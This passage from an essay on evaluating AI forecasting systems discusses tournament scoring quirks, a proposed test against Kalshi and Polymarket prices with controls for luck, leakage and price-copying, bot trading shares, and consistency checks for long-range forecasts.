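Bots and people also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on August 20, while it was still running. The leaders were:

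| Place | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibitions than to stringent contests. The scoring supports his view, because a single question can change an entrant's score a lot. A peer score takes the logarithm of the probability an entrant gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the average for the other entrants, and multiplies by 100. Laertes would gain the 40 points between first and second place by giving 90% to the actual outcome of one question when its rival gave it 60%.

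The Cup adds up these scores, so an above-average forecaster climbs by answering more questions. The same happened in the spring FutureEval tournament, which also ranked bots by their totals. Two bots from Preseen had nearly identical averages, but the one with 18.25 finished second and the one with 18.26 finished fifth. Their totals imply that the higher-placed bot answered 290 questions and the other 228. Cassi came sixth with an average of 14.2, two places above a bot that averaged 16.0 on fewer questions.

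Peer scores in the Cup also average over the whole time that a question is open, which rewards constant attention. Suppose news on a 40-day question justifies moving from 50% to 95%, and a bot moves at once while a person takes a week. If the event happens, the bot gains about 11 points from that week alone, even though both drew the same conclusion from the news. Those points reflect faster updating, which is useful to anyone who needs current forecasts, rather than better judgment.

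Entrants can also learn from each other. Once Metaculus reveals the crowd's median on a question, a bot can copy it, and the crowd has a better long-run record on the site than nearly all of its members. A high place in the Cup shows that a bot can compete with skilled people under these rules, but without an interval around the points, it supports none of the three findings about accuracy.

### From a panel to a price

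If an AI matches a panel of top forecasters, we can infer very little about how it compares with liquid market prices, because a panel may be better than the market on one subject and worse on another. The AIA Forecaster was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, but Alur and colleagues found it slightly less accurate than the price on liquid markets. On Federal Reserve decisions, the AI was level with the market, and the human panel appeared to be ahead of both.

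Small differences also add up. If an AI's Brier score is within 0.01 of a panel's and the panel's is within 0.01 of a market's, the AI could still trail the market by almost 0.02, nearly eight times the gain from correcting a five-point mispricing. Showing that an AI has an edge over a market price therefore requires testing it against that price.

Where no market exists, an AI that nearly ties with a good panel is valuable even without a claim that it beats an efficient human aggregate. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. A company that could never afford to ask ten professionals hundreds of questions could ask an AI instead, if it can accept forecasts that might be a few points worse.

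## A test design that would rule out the other explanations

None of the tests described so far rules out every other explanation of a good result, but between them they use most of the necessary controls. An evaluator could combine these in one test lasting a year:

1. The developers enter one system and lodge a sealed copy of its code, prompts and model version. The evaluator publishes the rule for choosing questions, the analysis and the result that would count as success.
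2. Every Monday at noon, a program lists all Kalshi and Polymarket contracts with at least $100,000 of trading, a spread of no more than two cents, a midpoint between 10 and 90 cents and a closing date 7 to 90 days away. It groups contracts that depend on the same event, draws 60 groups at random and picks one contract from each.
3. Two copies of the system forecast every contract. One sees the current price and the other doesn't.
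4. The program saves the full order book when each forecast arrives, and again an hour and a day later.
5. The evaluator keeps the forecasts secret until the contracts resolve, then compares both copies with the recalibrated price and calculates the profit available at the quoted prices.
6. If the system passes, another evaluator repeats the test on new questions.

The thresholds are one reasonable choice among many. Sixty contracts a week make 3,120 in a year, about enough to detect an AI that correctly fixes five-point errors. An AI that is sometimes wrong when it disagrees with the market would need a longer test.

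| Other explanation of a good result | Control |
|---|---|
| Luck | About 3,100 separate events, with one contract from each |
| Selection among many entrants | A public register of every system entered, and a second test for any that passes |
| Leakage | Questions that are still open when the system forecasts |
| Copying the price | A copy of the system that can't see prices |
| A known bias | Comparison with the recalibrated price |
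| Later information | A market price saved when the forecast arrives, not before |
| Speed | Comparison with the price an hour and a day later |
| Prices at which nobody could trade | A saved order book, and profit calculated from the offers in it |

### Fixing the system and the analysis

The sealed copy has to include the search tools, because switching the search service in the ForecastGym backtest changed a model's score by more than the difference between models' scores. If a company withdraws or updates the model during the test, its replacement counts as a new entrant.

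The evaluator also needs to fix the analysis in advance. This means choosing whether to use the Brier or log score, the midpoint or the last trade, and one recalibration formula or several, and whether to drop cancelled contracts or count them at their refund value. These four choices allow 16 different analyses, each of which gives the AI another chance to pass by luck.

### Choosing questions and letting the system pass

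The rule requires busy markets because a thin market's price may reflect very little judgment. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites an experiment on the play-money exchange Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, especially in markets with few traders. An AI could beat such a price just by undoing a random trade.

A system that picks its own questions may do well by finding badly priced contracts, which is a different skill from forecasting an arbitrary event. In Zhang and colleagues' trading test, the researchers chose the Kalshi markets, but the models could search all of Polymarket by keyword, category or volatility. Letting the models search is closer to how a real trader works, but the difference in setup makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

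Knowing when the market is probably right is part of good judgment, so the AI should be allowed to pass. When it does, the evaluator enters the market price as the AI's forecast, which makes the gap between the AI's score and the market's zero, and keeps the question in the average. Suppose an AI answers 300 of 3,000 questions and has an average gap of +0.010 on those. Its average gap over the whole list is +0.001. Someone deciding whether to consult the AI on every question needs the smaller figure. Counting the passes hardly affects statistical significance, because they add neither gains nor noise.

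The copy that can't see prices should give a probability for every question, even when it would otherwise abstain. A question without a market would have no price to use instead.

### Which price to record

An AI agent may spend 20 minutes researching a question. If the evaluator saves the price at the start and news breaks five minutes later, the AI can read the news and beat a price that hadn't yet reacted. The evaluator can remove this advantage by saving the order book when the forecast arrives. Comparing the same forecast with later prices shows whether the AI's only advantage was speed. If the forecast is still more accurate than the price a day later, the AI did more than read the news first.

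The evaluator should score the AI against both the midpoint and the nearest price at which it could have traded, which is the ask if its forecast is higher and the bid if it is lower. The AI should count as more accurate only if it beats both. The two-cent limit on the spread also excludes contracts like the one on Kirk Cousins, where the size of Claude's lead depended on which price was used.

### One copy with the price and one without

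*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's forecasts made with and without the market price on 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. The model used information from a week before each call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with no documents and no price | 0.264 |
| Model with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
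| The same, with the price added as one more fact | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Market price | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

Giving the model the price improved its Brier score by 0.032, and instructions on how to use the price improved it by another 0.020, which is another reason to fix the prompt in advance. Even with the best instructions, the model's revised forecast scored slightly worse than the price alone. Only the blend beat the price, by 0.0010. The scores imply that the revised forecast typically differed from the price by 12 points, so the blend differed by under four. With differences that small, the blend's lead would have a standard error of about 0.0009 if the 856 contracts were independent. They came from only 70 calls, so the real standard error is probably larger and the lead could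 easily be luck.

In the proposed test, a win by the copy without prices would be the strongest result, because the AI would have beaten the market using only its own research. If that copy loses, its forecasts may still add information, which the encompassing test can detect. The copy that sees prices is a more practical test of whether someone who already knows the price should also consult the AI. It could win by noticing that two prices contradict each other or by correcting a bias that the recalibration missed, but not by repeating the market price. If it won while the other copy's forecasts added nothing to the price, one of these would be the likelier explanation.

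Keeping prices from an AI that searches the web is hard, as the World Cup forecasts showed. The evaluator can pass each web page through a separate program that deletes odds, prices and published forecasts, then check a sample of the filtered pages by hand. Some hints will get through, such as an article that describes one candidate as a heavy favourite. Because those hints can help this copy of the AI, a narrow loss to the market is more trustworthy than a narrow win.

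### Whose judgment is in the price

A market price is not the average opinion of the public. In Crane and Strumpf's data on Kalshi's 2024 election markets, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and men for 97%. The price is not exactly the traders' average opinion either. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a 2006 result by the economist Charles Manski that prices only partly reveal what traders believe on average.

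Software now does much of the trading. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) covers every Polymarket trade from September 2025 to mid-August 2026. The company, which sells blockchain data, classed an account as machine-run if it placed orders in all 24 hours of some day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. The 0.5% of accounts that met this test made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money. By August, trades with a machine-run account on at least one side accounted for 49% of the money. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports much higher figures from Bloomberg, which put bots at 5% of accounts and 75% of volume.

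Neither count shows how much of the price comes from AI judgment. Many bots probably follow simple formulas. An agent that trades every two hours, like the one in Gu and colleagues' pilot, would be counted as a person under Bitquery's definition. AI's share seems likely to grow. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting its users' AI agents trade event contracts through Kalshi, according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

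AI traders could hide an AI's edge over people by moving the market price toward its forecast. If human traders would price a contract at 50 cents, but the AI correctly puts the chance at 60%, its expected gain over the human price is 0.010. If other traders use similar systems and have already pushed the price to 58 cents, the gain falls to 0.0004, and the number of questions needed to detect it rises from 750 to about 18,800. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

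AI traders could also make an AI forecaster look better than it is. If badly designed bots push a correct price of 60 cents down to 55, an AI that forecasts 60% beats the market without being more accurate than the human traders were. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) gives some reason to expect such errors, because AI agents trading in experimental markets pooled their information less well as the problem became more complex.

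Deleting the machines' trades from the record wouldn't recover a human price, because people react to prices that machines have moved. Choosing slower markets helps somewhat, since machines accounted for 55% of the money on Polymarket contracts with less than 15 minutes left but only 16% on those with more than a week. Even in slower markets, a win shows only that the AI beat a market that includes machines. To claim that an AI beats a *human* aggregate, the evaluator also needs a panel of skilled forecasters who agree not to use AI and who answer a random subset of the questions at the same time.

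### Edges that disappear after publication

If an AI's forecasts are good and public, other traders will copy them and the prices will move. To avoid this during the test, the evaluator can publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of each week's forecasts. Once the contracts resolve, the evaluator releases the forecasts and anyone can check that they match the code. The developers don't have to reveal how the system works, so a trader who says that disclosure would ruin a method can still take the test. The developers should also agree not to trade on the forecasts until the evaluator has saved the last price.

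If the AI's edge disappears after the results are published, traders may have absorbed its insight, or the original result may have been luck. Running the old system unchanged on new questions helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose it used to differ from the market price by five points and its probabilities were always correct, so it scored 0.0025 better than the market. If traders have absorbed its insight, it might now differ by only one point and score 0.0001 better. If the earlier result was luck and prices are accurate, it will still differ by five points but score 0.0025 worse.

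A smaller disagreement isn't enough by itself, because traders who copied a useless system would also bring prices closer to its forecasts, but make them less accurate. The check also works only while the old system can still interpret the news, so it is best run within months.

### How existing studies compare

Gu and colleagues come closest to this design. They recorded a market price alongside each of 94,453 forecasts, but they used raw prices and didn't test the same models without the prices. Kim and colleagues tested forecasts with and without the price, but only on past contracts of a single type. Zhang and colleagues traded real money at the prices on offer, but mostly on the weather. ForecastBench separates entries that are allowed to use prices from those that aren't, but the prices it supplies are usually ten days old, and some come from sites where people don't bet real money.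 The live check of the AIA Forecaster hid the price, but only 64 markets closed in time. The TimeSeek backtest also hid the price, but its markets had already resolved. Ding and colleagues used odds that many bettors had tried to correct, but for only 104 matches, and their agents could look up the odds.

### Questions that resolve too late or never

A market test can't score a forecast for 2050 in time to be useful, but an evaluator can check immediately whether related forecasts contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for systems whose answers people can't verify. For example, if an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of those forecasts is wrong.

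Some contradictions put a lower bound on the forecasts' error. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 70% chance. Lowering these to 40% and 60% improves the average Brier score of the two forecasts by 0.01, whether or not the event happens. But this doesn't show whether 40% is close to the true chance.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured contradictions in a model's probabilities by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. One model gave a stock's return a 40% chance of falling in one range and a 38.33% chance of falling in a separate range, but an 81.67% chance of falling in either. Someone who bet a third of a unit on each of the two ranges and a third against the combined range would gain 0.011 whatever happened. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked,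 while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More consistent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

That correlation doesn't make consistency a substitute for accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, note that answering 50% to everything passes several of their checks. They also found that some checks tracked accuracy better than others. Violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the simpler rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

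Making forecasts consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), one method removed every contradiction the researchers measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts cut contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9%, from 0.152 to 0.138. That improvement is relative to the original AI forecasts, so it isn't evidence that the model beats a market.

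An AI can also be inconsistent and still have better judgment than people. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board can't change who should win. In about 180 of them, doing so changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Consistency checks can therefore find mistakes in long-range forecasts, but they can't settle whether an AI is better than people. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, when researchers can check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate over several years.

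### From priced questions to unpriced ones

Exchanges list questions that attract traders, have clear rules for deciding the answer, and usually get newspaper coverage. A company's question about its own project may have none of these features, so even a convincing win over Kalshi would be only moderate evidence that the AI would judge it well. The copy of the AI that can't see prices gives the more relevant record, and the evaluator can check whether its accuracy falls on questions with little news coverage or distant deadlines.

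Some unpriced questions are conditional. They ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a market crash if the Democrats win. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters.

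Causal questions are even harder. A recession may be more likely after a Democratic victory because a weak economy helped the Democrats win, not because of anything they do in office. Researchers can't observe what would have happened if the Democrats had lost. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. This gives them a known answer to score against, although success in a game may not carry over to economic policy. Forecasting the results of randomised trials before they start would test causal judgment on real events.

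An AI with a good general record can also be weak on a particular subject. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. Repeated misses in the same direction are evidence of bad judgment, though a single surprise at 5% is not.

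A company that wants to rely on an AI for decisions should test it on the company's own questions. It could ask the AI and a group of experienced staff about a few hundred projects due to finish within a year, without showing either side the other's answers. The staff's median answer would serve as the human benchmark, in place of a market price.
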